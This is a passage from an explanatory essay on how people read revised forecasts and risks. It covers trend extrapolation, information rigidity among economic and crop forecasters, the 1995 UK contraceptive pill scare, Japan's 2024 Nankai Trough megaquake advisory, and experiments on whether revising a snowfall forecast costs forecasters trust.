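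A small study of avalanche warnings appears to have found the opposite of the landslide study. Hovem, Mannberg and Terum (2018), in *Do trends in forecasted avalanche danger affect our perception*, gave 63 people who work in places exposed to avalanches two scenarios in which the forecast danger was now at level 3. On average, the participants judged the present hazard to be higher when the level had fallen from 4 than when it had risen from 2.

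This does not contradict the trend effect, because someone can think that a slope is still dangerous today and also expect tomorrow's warning to be lower. It fits less well with the landslide ranking, in which most students expected the rising risk to cause more worry. The students were guessing how residents would feel, while the avalanche group judged the hazard themselves and had relevant experience. They may have reasoned that a slope at level 4 the day before was probably near the top of level 3 now. Hohle and Teigen acknowledge a similar argument about their own mountains, that a formerly red one has the more sinister "track record".

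### What might explain the trend effect

Hohle and Teigen suggest that people confuse a change in the forecast with a change in the world, and some details of their data fit this. Students who believed more strongly in human-caused climate change expected higher warming forecasts and were more inclined to expect a falling harvest forecast to keep falling. They were evidently thinking about the climate as well as the numbers.

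The participants had some excuse for the confusion, because those given the American version read that forecasts could change because of improved models or "changes in the factors affecting the climate". A reader could fairly conclude that conditions had worsened since 2000 and would go on worsening. That reasoning is flawed because Knutsen could foresee the same worsening and should already have allowed for it in her 70%. In a cleaner test, researchers would tell participants that only the calculation had changed, as Japan's earthquake committee told the public in September 2025. If people still extrapolated, confusion about the world could not be the whole explanation.

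Another possibility is that people look for patterns. Psychologists had already found that three similar results in a row are enough for people to see a streak. Hohle and Teigen propose a "rule of two" for forecasts, because people assume that an expert revises a figure deliberately, not at random. The effect disappears when a forecast goes from 70% to 60% and back to 70%, which supports this account.

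Harvey and Reimers (2012), in *Trend damping*, found that people continuing longer series of data flattened trends that were steeper than those they usually meet and exaggerated trends that were shallower. In the table, the most common guess in every group was a straight continuation, such as 80% after 60% and 70%. The averages look like flattening, with most of the guesses moving by less than the last revision, because they also include people who kept the last figure or reversed direction.

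The questionnaires may also have encouraged extrapolation. In ordinary conversation, people mention things because they are relevant, so a participant who reads that the figure used to be 60% may assume she is supposed to use it. Hohle and Teigen accept that this could have made the effect stronger than it would be in real life, but they point out that it doesn't explain why people used the old figure as they did. Participants could also have used both figures by averaging them, but few did.

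Readers make the same assumption outside the laboratory. IRI's February 2015 briefing gave the old El Niño figure beside the new one, as news reports routinely do. If readers expect the trend to continue because someone chose to mention the old number, they should do so whenever a report gives both.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the experiments don't separate them well. The result from the broken sequence also fits the idea that people correct for stubborn experts. A forecaster who goes from 70% to 60% and back is plainly not stubborn, so her latest figure needs no correction. The computer study counts against that idea more directly, though participants may have believed the institute was slow to update its model.

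### Forecasters who really do revise too slowly

If experts really are slow to revise their forecasts, participants who expected further changes in the same direction may have been right. Economists have tested whether experts are slow by studying fixed-event forecasts, successive forecasts of the same thing, such as growth in a particular year. If forecasters use all their information, one revision should not help to predict the next. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of them, successive revisions tended to go in the same direction.

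In *Information Rigidities*, Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014) measured this tendency in 188,639 forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries, made between 1989 and 2010. They compared the change in forecasts over each three-month period with the change over the previous one. For the average of all forecasters in a country, the coefficient was about 0.5, so if the average forecast had just fallen by one point, it would typically fall by another half a point over the next three months.

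For individual forecasters, the coefficient was only 0.13 in advanced economies and 0.23 in emerging ones. Revisions to the average forecast are more predictable than individual revisions because news takes time to spread through a group. Suppose every forecaster expects 3% growth, and news arrives that justifies a forecast of 1%. If half of those still at 3% revise to 1% each quarter, the average goes from 3% to 2%, then to 1.5% and 1.25%. Each fall is half the size of the one before, even though no forecaster has revised more than once.

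An average forecast can also lag when everyone updates promptly. Each forecaster may see a different piece of the evidence and sensibly move only partway, because what she saw might be a fluke. The flukes cancel out across the group, so the average moves too little, although no forecaster can tell from her own information that she should have moved further. Dovern and colleagues think this better explains most of the lag. They found that 80–90% of forecasters revised at least once in any three months, which is far too many for infrequent updating to be the main cause.

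A similar lag appears in forecasts of American inflation. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared professional forecasters' average forecasts from 1969 to 2010 with actual inflation. For every percentage point the average forecast had risen, inflation turned out to be another 1.23 points above the new forecast, on average (standard error 0.50). They calculated that forecasters gave about 55% weight to their old forecast and 45% to new information. The published version (2015) reports the same kind of lag in American and international data.

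The 1.23 and the 55% measure the same process. If each revision is 0.55 times the one before, a one-point revision is followed by revisions of 0.55, 0.55², 0.55³ and so on, which add up to 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22 points.

Forecasters may also hold back deliberately. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters processed news slowly, as if they disliked the inconsistency of large, rapid changes. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show how this would work. Suppose a forecaster wants to be accurate but also wants to avoid contradicting her last forecast. She chooses a published figure F to make this sum as small as possible:

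(B − F)² + α(F − L)²

B is her true best estimate, L is the last figure she published, and α measures how much she dislikes changing it. The solution is to publish F = (B + αL) ÷ (1 + α), a weighted average of B and L. If α is 1, she moves halfway from L to B, so a forecaster who had published 60% and now believed 80% would publish 70%. With no further news, she would publish 75% next time. The Oslo students who saw Knutsen go from 60% to 70% guessed 75.4% on average, as though they thought she had moved only halfway to her best estimate.

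Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that reputation is the main cause of the lag in inflation forecasts. They found similar results for consumers and for expectations implied by financial markets, and neither consumers nor market participants have a forecasting reputation to protect.

Crop forecasts are closer to the grain experiment. Isengildina, Irwin and Good (2006), in *Are Revisions to USDA Crop Production Forecasts Smoothed?*, studied the US Department of Agriculture's corn and soybean forecasts over 35 seasons. The revisions tended to continue in the same direction, partly because farmers were too cautious in assessing their own fields. In several cases, this pattern made the forecasts meaningfully less accurate.

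*Information Rigidities in USDA Production Forecasts*, a summary by the American agricultural economists' association, reports on a later study that found no significant evidence that the department deliberately smoothed its forecasts. The study attributed the lag to information that was too costly or too unreliable. On average, the department gave old information a weight of 20–50% in production forecasts and 5–45% in forecasts of yield (the harvest per unit of land).

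### Evidence that points the other way

Forecasters do not always revise slowly. *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, a Bank of England study, found that UK inflation forecasts were biased, but it found no significant sign that one revision predicted the next once its tests allowed for overlap in the data. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that forecasters reacted without much delay after the attacks of 11 September 2001. News of such a dramatic event reaches everyone at once, so little is left to spread later.

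Economists also disagree about individual forecasters, who matter most for the experiments because Knutsen was one person. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individuals typically react too strongly to news, even though their average forecast reacts too weakly. If such a forecaster raised a forecast, the best guess would be that the next revision will partly reverse the rise. Jeff Fuhrer studied individual answers to two surveys of professional forecasters and one of American consumers, and found that people react much too weakly. The small positive coefficients found by Dovern and colleagues support Fuhrer's finding.

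Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what people are estimating. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2023) gave experimental participants the same information for two tasks. Participants reacted too little when they inferred the underlying state of affairs and too much when they forecast a future outcome. A person can therefore be slow to accept that the economy has changed and still put too much weight on the latest news when forecasting.

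Published forecasts can also move in jumps. Baley and Turen (2024) found in *Lumpy Forecasts* that professional inflation forecasts stay unchanged for a while and then change substantially, and they argue that a published forecast can differ from what the forecaster believes. If a large revision brings the published forecast back into line with the forecaster's belief, readers have less reason to expect another.

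Growth and inflation forecasts also differ from probabilities of single events. For such probabilities, the closest comparison is with the volunteer forecasters in Augenblick and Rabin's data, whose probabilities moved too much and so tended to drift back towards 50%. Someone who saw one of those volunteers raise a probability from 60% to 70% should, if anything, have expected it to fall slightly.

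### How much of the extrapolation this excuses

The coefficients give a rough standard for judging the participants' guesses. After rises and falls of 10 points, the Oslo students' guesses about warming were 13.2 points apart. The revisions themselves were 20 points apart, so the students carried forward about 66% of the last revision. Comparing the two groups removes any general tendency to guess high or low. By the same calculation, the Americans carried forward about 65% for the scientist and 49% for the computer. The figures were 85% for probabilities and 43% for amounts in the grain study, and 33% for sea level.

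Most of these are close to or above 50%, which would be the right figure for the average forecast of a panel of economists. For a single economist, the right figure was 13–23% in Dovern and colleagues' data. So even if Knutsen resembled those economists, her readers expected about three to five times as much further warming in her forecasts as they should have.

The gap between forecasts is a bigger problem for this defence. A panel that closes half its remaining lag every three months has closed 99.9% of it after two and a half years. Knutsen's two reports were 13 years apart, so she would have absorbed any news she was slow to take in during 2000 long before she published her 2013 figure. Reluctance to depart from her previous report could last that long, if she published nothing in between. The defence therefore covers her and the grain expert only if they deliberately held back.

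The department's crop forecasts don't support the grain experiment either, because they cover harvests a few months away, with new reports arriving from farms. The fictional expert in the experiment was forecasting the harvest of 2100 at intervals of ten years or more.

A computer calculates each forecast afresh and has no reputation to protect, so the defence hardly applies to it, yet most people extrapolated its forecasts as well. The defence also fails when the two forecasts come from different experts, because the second expert has no earlier forecast of her own to defend.

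The defence applies best to the three cities. Two weeks is short enough that an institute could still be absorbing news, and people who saw one city expected, on average, a further change of about 47% of the last revision, much like a reader of consensus growth forecasts. But the most common guess was another full 15 points, which would be too much even for those forecasts. Also, the evidence of slow revision comes from economists and crop forecasters, and an earthquake institute may behave differently.

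Readers can foresee the direction of some revisions, such as the small yearly rise in the old Nankai Trough figure. A person asked for a single guess may also give the most likely next figure instead of the average, and for an asteroid like 2024 YR4 the most likely figure was higher. This could explain why some participants expected 70% to rise, but not why others expected the same 70% to fall, when the two cases differed only in the earlier number.

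The defence does not cover the landslide ranking or the verdict on the downgraded forecast. The students did not predict a new warning for the mountains, and once an event has happened, the forecaster has no forecast left to revise.

Extrapolating correctly would not have helped much, even with economic forecasts that did lag. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite a calculation by the economist Christopher Crowe, who adjusted consensus forecasts from 2007 to 2009 for their latest revisions. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by about 5%.

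## How the earlier figure colours the present one

Hohle and Teigen mostly asked people to guess the next forecast. The psychologists Sam Maglio and Evan Polman tested whether the earlier figure also affects how people react to the current one, such as when they decide whether to pack an umbrella. In the ten studies of *Revising Probability Estimates* (2016), they kept the current probability the same and varied the one before it.

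### The same 30% from above and below

*How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making*, by Collins, describes a study of 76 people on a university campus. They read a scientific estimate of the chance that climate change would drive barn swallows to extinction by 2050. The current estimate was 30% for everyone, but the earlier one had been 20%, 30% or 40%. Participants then rated how close the extinction felt on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the estimate rise rated the extinction about 11% closer than those who saw no change, and 36% closer than those who saw it fall.

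Judging by these figures, the fall had more effect than the rise. People who saw no change felt the extinction was about 23% closer than those who saw a fall (1.36 ÷ 1.11 = 1.23). That comparison is rough because each group had only about 25 people.

Maglio and Polman found the same pattern for weather forecasts, the existence of alien life, male birth control pills and pillows that improve sleep. In a study about the chance of permanent damage to the ocean's salinity, people who saw the estimate rise to 30% were also willing to pay more for an eco-friendly product than people who saw it fall to 30%. *What are the Odds?* (Vrablicz, 2021), a master's thesis that tried to extend the finding, reports that the effect on felt closeness appeared with revisions as small as 5 points and as large as 30.

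Two studies took place outside the laboratory. In Chicago sports bars, revisions to the Blackhawks' chance of winning ice hockey's Stanley Cup affected how much liquor bartenders expected to sell. At a farmers' market, shoppers chose between two free bottles of wine. The cheaper bottle had no risk of being spoiled, and the more expensive one had a 15% risk. The University of Toronto paper *What’s the likelihood of THAT happening?* reports that shoppers were more willing to take the expensive bottle if its risk had fallen from 20% than if it had risen from 10%.

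The wine study is the most informative because people made a real choice. A shopper who takes the bottle home has the same 15% chance of a spoiled wine whether the figure rose or fell to 15%, so the earlier figure should matter only if it adds information that the 15% leaves out.

### Momentum, and a replication that failed

Maglio and Polman's explanation is psychological momentum, the feeling that something already moving will keep moving. People who see a probability rise expect it to rise further, so the event already feels nearer. When participants had reason to believe that no more revisions would follow, the direction of the last revision no longer affected how close the event felt. This is good evidence for the explanation and links these reactions to the trend effect.

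It also suggests that the mistake lies in expecting an estimate to rise on average. Someone who expects this is being consistent if she already feels that the event is closer than the current figure implies.

The possible changes to a probability estimate have to average zero, but they don't have to be equally likely. Maglio's statement to the university that an estimate of 30% is "equally likely to go up or down or stay flat" is therefore not quite right.

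There is little evidence from other researchers. Vrablicz wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet replicated the effect of revisions on how close an event feels. In her own preregistered experiment, 106 people in Austria and Germany read about four plans, including a camping trip that depended on the weather. The chance of sunshine had either risen from 90% to 95% or fallen from 100% to 95%. On a scale from 1 (very close) to 7 (very distant), the average ratings across the four plans were 3.18 after a rise and 3.19 after a fall.

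Given the spread of her participants' answers, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.4 points either side of that tiny difference. Her experiment could therefore have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as the barn swallow study suggests.

However, her test differed from the originals in ways that may matter. An estimate of 95% can rise by only 5 more points, which leaves little room for momentum, whereas the final probabilities in Maglio and Polman's studies of felt closeness were all below 50%. She also gave people the chance of sunshine but asked how close the camping trip felt. That mismatch is a less likely explanation, because she used the same kind of question in an earlier experiment and found a clear difference between plans 95% likely to go ahead and plans 95% likely to fall through (2.86 against 4.52).

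Maglio and Polman also drew on a broader theory that unlikely events feel distant and that people think about distant things more abstractly. The second part has replicated poorly. The entry *Seeing the forest when entry is unlikely* in FORRT's database of replications lists two attempts with 115 and 120 people, compared with 20 and 34 in the original experiments. Neither found that likelihood changed how abstractly people thought. But the revision effect depends only on the first part, that more likely events feel closer, and Vrablicz's earlier experiment supports that.

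Hohle and Teigen's invented earthquake forecasts had little effect on people's worry, which is another reason for caution. The earlier figure probably affects how near a moderately likely event feels, but almost all the evidence comes from one pair of researchers, and it doesn't show how large the effect is outside their studies.

If the effect is real, whoever chooses the comparison can influence readers without changing the current figure. On 19 February 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 had an impact probability of about 1.5%. A journalist could truthfully have reported this as down from 3.1% the day before, or up from 0.05% in December. Maglio similarly suggests that marketers emphasise a rising trend and, when the trend is falling, give only the latest figure or assure customers that the trend is not meaningful.

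### A doubled risk of blood clots

How a writer expresses the size of a change can matter as much as the choice of earlier figure. In an example from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), a treatment cuts the risk of a bad outcome from 8% to 4%, which is a relative fall of 50% and an absolute fall of 4 percentage points. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* advises against giving the public relative figures because they are larger, more persuasive and easier to misread. Adding the absolute figure may not help. EFSA cites experiments in which the relative figure still influenced people's preferences when they had both.

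In October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned doctors and pharmacists about "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contain one of two newer hormones. Three studies had found that these pills doubled the risk of blood clots in the veins compared with older pills. About 1.5 million women were taking them, according to The Independent.

In absolute terms, the yearly risk of a clot was about 1 in 7,000 for women on the older pills and about 2 in 7,000 for women on the newer ones. Switching to an older pill would lower a woman's risk by about 0.014 percentage points. If she stopped taking the pill and became pregnant, her risk would go up, because pregnancy causes more clots than either kind of pill.

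The committee still had a reason to act. One extra clot a year for every 7,000 women is about 214 among 1.5 million, and a few of those would be fatal. Even a tiny difference in each woman's risk can be worth a regulator's attention, particularly when an older pill does the same job.

Whether the newer pills doubled the risk of clots was disputed for years. After the warning, their share of pill use in Britain fell from 53% to 14%. If they doubled the risk, the overall rate of clots among pill users should have fallen by about a quarter, from 1.53 to 1.14 times the rate on older pills. Medical records showed no significant change, but the confidence interval included a fall of up to 22%, so the records only narrowly contradicted a doubling. Hollander's *Most Refined Analysis to Date Confirms Link* reported that a later analysis of a large British database found a higher risk with the newer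 pills.

### Did the warning cause the rise in abortions?

Abortions rose by about 8% the following year, which the BBC attributed to women changing or abandoning their pills. In England and Wales the increase was roughly 13,000. The timing fits that explanation, because abortions had been falling since 1990 and family planning clinics reported a surge in demand within months of the warning.

Women also appear to have stopped taking the pill suddenly, although the committee had urged them to finish their current course and then see a doctor. The Independent cited a report by the British Pregnancy Advisory Service in which 41% of women had stopped immediately and 61% had not finished the course. The charity carried out 18% of abortions in England and Wales, so it was likely to see women who had become pregnant after stopping, and those shares may be far too high for pill users in general.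 In a Bristol survey reported in The Independent's *The risks of telling all*, only 12% had stopped immediately.

Prescriptions changed even less. *The impact of the October 1995 pill scare* used records from 100 general practices and found that the proportion of women prescribed any pill was only 3.5% lower six months later. Most women who stopped taking the newer pills seem to have switched to another pill.

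A fall of 3.5% could still account for many abortions. If 1.5 million women were about half of all pill users, the fall represents roughly 100,000 women. About one in eight of them would need to have had an abortion within the year to produce the whole increase, which is high but not impossible if many went without contraception. The prescription figure also leaves out women who stopped for a few weeks, became pregnant and returned to the pill.

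After a similar pill scare in the Netherlands in 1977, the abortion rate rose by 22% and births by 6%. The abortion rate took five years to return to its earlier level.

The warning very probably caused a substantial part of the rise, but nobody can be confident that it caused all 13,000 additional abortions. Every woman in the country could hear the news at the same time, which left no comparison group. Abortions in England and Wales also kept rising in 1997 and 1998, which could reflect lasting distrust of the pill, as in the Netherlands, or a cause unrelated to the warning.

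It is even harder to blame the harm on the word "doubled" in particular. Mansour and Szarewski (1999) point out in *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'* that the regulator issued the warning before the studies were published, and that many doctors received its letter only after the news had broken. A frightened patient might have called a doctor who knew no more than she did. Either a calmer announcement with absolute figures or a letter that arrived a week earlier might have prevented much of the harm.

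### A megaquake advisory at odds of 1 in 200

In Britain, many people may have reacted too strongly to a large relative increase in a small risk. Japan's first Nankai Trough advisory, in August 2024, announced a similar kind of increase, but many people did little in response.

The advisory followed a magnitude 7.1 earthquake at the edge of the trough. Officials based it on worldwide records from 1904 to 2014. Of 1,437 earthquakes of at least magnitude 7, six (about 0.4%) were followed within a week by one of magnitude 8 or more in the same area. The Japan Times (2024) put the chance for the Nankai Trough at around 0.5% to 0.6%. The usual chance in any week is about 0.1%, so the risk was four to six times its normal level, but a week without a megaquake was still more than 99% likely.

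Official messages did not always include those numbers. In *Regarding the Nankai Trough Earthquake (Megaquake warning)* (Omura, 2024), the governor of Aichi, a prefecture on the threatened coast, told residents that the possibility of a megaquake was "higher than usual". The governor asked them to check their preparations and be ready to evacuate, but did not say what the usual chance was, how much it had risen or how long the increase would last. A resident could reasonably have imagined anything from a negligible change to an even chance of disaster.

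University of Tokyo researchers surveyed people in the affected area online for three days from 9 August. About 80% knew of the advisory, and about 20% of those took no specific action, according to Jiji Press's *8割認知も2割「行動せず」 南海トラフ臨時情報* (2024). Only 8.1% checked that their furniture was secured against falling, and 2.1% changed travel plans. Naoya Sekiya, a professor at the university's disaster information centre, thought people had paid more attention to the assurance that they could carry on with daily life than to the call for caution. He blamed the government for an ambiguous message.

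In *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*, Ohtani and Hayashi reported a similar result from another internet survey. The advisory had little effect on preparedness, and 25% of people did nothing.

In a Cabinet Office survey that The Japan Times (2024) covered in November, more than 60% of at-risk municipalities said they too had been confused about how to respond, and 12.8% did not fully understand the system or know what to do under an advisory.

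People who did nothing had not necessarily misunderstood. Some may already have had water, food and an evacuation plan, and others may have judged, correctly, that a megaquake that week was very unlikely. Confusion among the officials who were supposed to advise them is harder to defend.

### When a small chance justifies a precaution

The seismologist Manabu Hashimoto argued that advisories issued at such low odds could disrupt life unnecessarily, and that regular warnings could make people complacent. He told The Japan Times that people should "stay prepared as though a major event could occur at any time". The August advisory hurt some tourism businesses during the summer holidays and led the prime minister to cancel a trip to Central Asia.

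The best argument for the advisory is that a precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely event if it is cheap and the event would be terrible. In simple terms, a precaution is worth its cost if:

cost < chance of the event × loss the precaution would prevent

Suppose a precaution would prevent a loss of 1 million yen if a megaquake struck this week. In a normal week, when the chance is 0.1%, the precaution is worth up to 1,000 yen. During the advisory, when the chance is 0.5%, it is worth up to 5,000 yen. If it costs 3,000 yen for the week, it therefore makes sense during the advisory but not before, even though it will almost certainly prove unnecessary.

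Hashimoto is right about anything that costs less than 1,000 yen a week, because it was already worthwhile. Bolting a bookcase to the wall, for example, costs little and protects people for years. An advisory is most useful for temporary measures that would be too much trouble to keep up, such as having a frail relative stay inland for a few days or postponing a night at a beachside hotel. By this standard, telling people to go about their lives while taking extra care was sensible, but the advice needed examples of extra care.

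In 2013, a government team estimated that a magnitude 9.1 earthquake in the trough could kill up to 323,000 people. If the average megaquake would kill a tenth as many, a 0.4-percentage-point rise in the chance of one for a week would add about 130 expected deaths. If the advisory made people alert enough to prevent one in twenty of those deaths, it would save six or seven lives on average each time Japan issued one. The one in twenty is only an assumption, and the surveys give little reason to think the first advisory achieved it.

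A large earthquake can also follow a smaller one soon enough for temporary measures to help. Toda, Stein and Sevilgen cite the magnitude 7.0 earthquake that struck Kumamoto in 2016, about 28 hours after a magnitude 6.0 shock in nearly the same place. They note that such large foreshocks are rare.

### What a reader needs to judge a change

A phrase such as "doubled" or "five times higher" gives only the ratio between two risks. To judge how much a change matters, a reader needs both risk levels, the absolute difference between them, and the period they cover.

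| Change | Before | After | Ratio | Absolute difference | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot, older pill compared with newer pill | 0.014% | 0.029% | 2 | 0.014 points | One year of use |
| Nankai megaquake, August 2024 advisory | about 0.1% | about 0.5% | about 5 | about 0.4 points | One week |
| Nankai megaquake, January 2025 update | 74–81% | 75–82% | 1.01 | 1 point | 30 years |
| 2024 YR4 hitting Earth, late January to 18 February 2025 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 2.4 | 1.8 points | One day in 2032 |

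The two Nankai rows show why the period matters. The January update has the larger absolute difference, but spread over thirty years it amounts to only about 0.003 percentage points a week. The advisory raised the estimated probability for the week it covered by more than a hundred times as much.

The same advisory barely changes the risk over thirty years. If the chance of a megaquake in that time is 75%, raising the risk for a single week from 0.1% to 0.5% brings the thirty-year figure to about 75.1%. Someone deciding where to buy a house could ignore that change, though the weekly increase might still affect where they choose to sleep that week.

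A small yearly risk can also add up over a long period. If the extra clot risk of 1 in 7,000 stayed the same every year, a woman who took the newer pill for ten years would face an extra risk of about 1 in 700. She would also need to know her own starting risk, because doubling it adds more if she is already prone to clots.

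## Whether revisions cost forecasters trust

A forecaster who gets better information may still hesitate to publish a new number, because people may decide from the change that she doesn't know what she is doing. But if she doesn't publish it, they will go on using a forecast she no longer believes.

On Wednesday, October 12, 2016, weather forecasters in western Washington warned of historic, destructive winds for that Saturday. By late Friday an extreme storm had clearly become less likely, but they didn't immediately downgrade the public forecast. The storm then shrank and moved further out to sea, and Saturday was merely windy. Local and national critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) gives this as an example of forecasters who stayed consistent to protect public trust and may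 have damaged it instead. We can't tell from this episode how much trust, if any, they would have lost by downgrading the forecast, particularly if the storm had then turned out as bad as they first feared.

NOAA treats consistency between successive forecasts as good practice, according to Burgeno. Other forecasters worry more about being wrong. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) draws on interviews with forecasting practitioners, several of whom feared that inaccurate forecasts would destroy trust in their organisations. One said that as misses accumulate, it becomes "a very easy story to tell" that forecasting is useless, even though that isn't a rational conclusion. Forecasters who avoid looking inconsistent are more likely to be wrong, so it matters whether inconsistency or inaccuracy damages trust more.

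### Closing schools for snow

*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020) reports three experiments in which Burgeno and her supervisor, the psychologist Susan Joslyn, measured the two effects on trust separately. Psychology students at the University of Washington advised schools on whether to close for snow on a Wednesday. The students saw a snowfall forecast from Monday and another from Tuesday, made their decision, and then learned how much snow had fallen.

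The rule was for students to close a school if they expected six inches of snow or more. Each student started with 120 points, and lost 2 points each time they closed a school and 6 each time they kept one open on a day with six inches of snow. At the end they received a dollar for every 4 points above 72, so nobody could earn more than $12.

Each student made 24 decisions, of which 16 counted towards the results and eight disguised the pattern. In half of the 16, Tuesday's forecast repeated Monday's, and in the other half it differed by an inch or two. Whether or not the forecast had changed, Tuesday's was exactly right half the time. Otherwise it was two inches out, which was always enough to point to the wrong decision. After each outcome, the students rated their trust in that week's forecasts on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "completely".

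| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 363 | 162 | 158 |
| Size of revisions | 1–2 inches | 2 inches | 2 inches |
| Revisions that crossed the six-inch line | half | half | all |
| Average trust, forecast unchanged | 3.21 | 3.32 | 3.40 |
| Average trust, forecast revised | 3.07 | 3.12 | 3.05 |
| Average trust, Tuesday's forecast right | 3.35 | 3.42 | 3.45 |
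| Average trust, Tuesday's forecast wrong | 2.93 | 3.03 | 3.00 |

In all three experiments, revisions lowered trust in forecasters, and errors lowered it more. An error lowered trust three times as much as a revision did in the first experiment, about twice as much in the second, and 1.3 times as much in the third.

The gap narrowed because revisions lowered trust more in the third experiment, by 0.35 points compared with 0.14 in the first. Every revision in the third experiment crossed the six-inch line, so Tuesday's forecast reversed the decision that Monday's had supported. Someone making a decision about a school can easily ignore a change from 4 inches to 5, but not one from 5 inches to 7.

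The students had also rated Tuesday's forecast before they knew the outcome. Revisions lowered those ratings by 0.14, 0.19 and 0.32 points, almost exactly as much as they lowered the ratings given afterwards. So the students didn't judge the forecaster more harshly for revising when they had nothing else to judge her by.

Participants also treated the revisions as information. In the first experiment, they considered a slightly wider range of snowfall possible when the forecast had changed. In the second, when Tuesday's forecast was 4 inches, they closed the schools 23% of the time if it had changed since Monday and 9% of the time if it hadn't.

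The students' own estimates of the snowfall do not fit the trend effect. When the two forecasts in the first experiment differed, each extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their estimates by 0.83 inches, and each extra inch in Monday's raised them by 0.11. If the students had expected the revision to continue, a higher Monday forecast would have lowered their estimates, because it would have meant a smaller rise or a bigger fall by Tuesday. Instead they gave the old forecast a little weight, as if averaging the two. The results may differ because Burgeno and Joslyn asked about the snow itself, whereas Hohle and Teigen mostly asked what an expert would forecast next.

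### How sure a forecaster needs to be

Burgeno and Joslyn advise forecasters not to sacrifice accuracy for consistency. Their main evidence is that students put more trust in forecasts that changed and were right than in forecasts that stayed the same and were wrong. Average trust was 3.25 versus 2.96 in the first experiment, 3.29 versus 3.10 in the second, and 3.21 versus 3.11 in the third, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

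That comparison would be enough to decide whether to revise if a forecaster knew that her new figure was right. Usually she only thinks it is more likely to be right than the old one, and if she abandons a forecast that would have been correct, she loses trust for both the revision and the error. The third experiment covers this case, because every revised forecast that was wrong had replaced a correct one.

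| Experiment 3 | Tuesday's forecast right | Tuesday's forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Monday's | 3.70 | 3.11 |
| Revised | 3.21 | 2.89 |

Forecasters who had the right answer on Monday and then changed it received the lowest rating. Hohle and Teigen found that people were similarly harsh towards a forecaster who cut a probability from 50% to 40% before the event happened.

Suppose a forecaster must choose between Monday's figure and a new one, and exactly one of them will turn out to be right. Let q be the chance that it is the new one. Her average trust rating will then be:

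If she revises: 3.21q + 2.89(1 − q)

If she keeps Monday's figure: 3.11q + 3.70(1 − q)

The two are equal when q is about 89%. If she is 75% sure of the new figure, her expected rating is 3.13 if she revises and 3.26 if she keeps the old one. If she cared only about her rating, she would keep Monday's figure unless she was almost 90% sure it was wrong. This cutoff is rough because it depends on differences of a few tenths of a point among 158 students, but it is well above the 50% at which the new figure becomes the better forecast.

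The forecaster would still be wrong to keep the old figure. If the chance is now 75%, schools that act on the old figure would make the wrong decision three times out of four. Forecasters want trust so that people will act on good information, and keeping that trust by publishing a number they don't believe helps nobody. The students also had no way of knowing that a forecaster had held something back. If the public found out, trust could fall by much more than a few tenths of a point.

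### Adding a probability to the forecast

In the first experiment, half the students also saw the chance of six inches or more, as in "4 inches of snow, but a 30% chance of 6 or more". Seeing this chance made no significant difference to their trust. The stated chances ranged from 30% to 60%, but snowfall reached six inches half the time regardless, so the probabilities didn't help students predict it.

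Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, tested the question again with calibrated probabilities and more realistic forecasts. They used the forecasts NOAA made for places in the eastern United States two days and one day before a snowstorm on 9 February 2017. They adjusted some probabilities to match how often six inches fell, and reversed the order of 19 pairs of forecasts so that more pairs went down from the first forecast to the second. The revisions were as large as eight inches. Each of 398 students made 130 school-closure decisions, and half of the students saw the probabilities.

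Average trust was 3.99 among students who saw the probabilities and 3.82 among those who didn't. In the statistical model, seeing the probabilities cut the odds of a lower trust rating by about 20% (95% confidence interval 1% to 35%). Errors also reduced trust slightly less when students saw the probabilities. Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower rating by 17% for students who saw only the snowfall figure and by 13% for those who also saw the probability.

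The probabilities raised trust more before the students learned how much snow had fallen than afterwards, so their benefit can't come only from making a wrong forecast easier to forgive. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that people know forecasts are uncertain and find a forecast more honest when it includes that uncertainty.

The contrast with the earlier null result suggests that probabilities help only if they are calibrated. But the two experiments also used different forecasts and different numbers of trials, which could explain the contrast.

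In Burgeno and Joslyn's study, larger revisions slightly raised trust. Each inch of revision lowered the odds of a worse trust rating by about 7%, and the gain was larger for students who saw the probabilities. Burgeno and Joslyn had preregistered the prediction that revisions would lower trust and that probabilities would limit the loss.

One of their explanations is that 61% of the revised forecasts went up, and in 72% of those cases even more snow fell than the second forecast had predicted. Students who expected the rise to continue would have felt vindicated. This is plausible, but it also limits how far the result generalises, because all 130 cases came from a single storm in which forecasts for neighbouring towns probably went wrong together. If the storm had weakened instead, the students could have learned the opposite lesson.

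Another explanation is that only 31% of the revisions crossed the six-inch line. That fits the earlier experiments, where revisions reduced trust the most when all of them crossed it.

Burgeno and Joslyn also suggest that revisions make people aware of uncertainty, so a later miss surprises them less. Each extra inch of revision widened the range of snowfall that students considered possible by 0.62 inches. But revisions also widened that range in the first 2020 experiment, and trust still fell. If this explanation is right, it probably applies only to revisions larger than the two inches tested in that experiment.

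Whatever their effect on trust, the probabilities improved students' decisions. Students lost 2 points for closing a school and 6 for leaving one open when six inches of snow fell, so closing was the better choice whenever the chance of six inches was above a third. Among students who saw the probabilities, the odds of closing a school were 44 times as high when the chance was above a third as when it was below, compared with 23 times as high among students who didn't see them.

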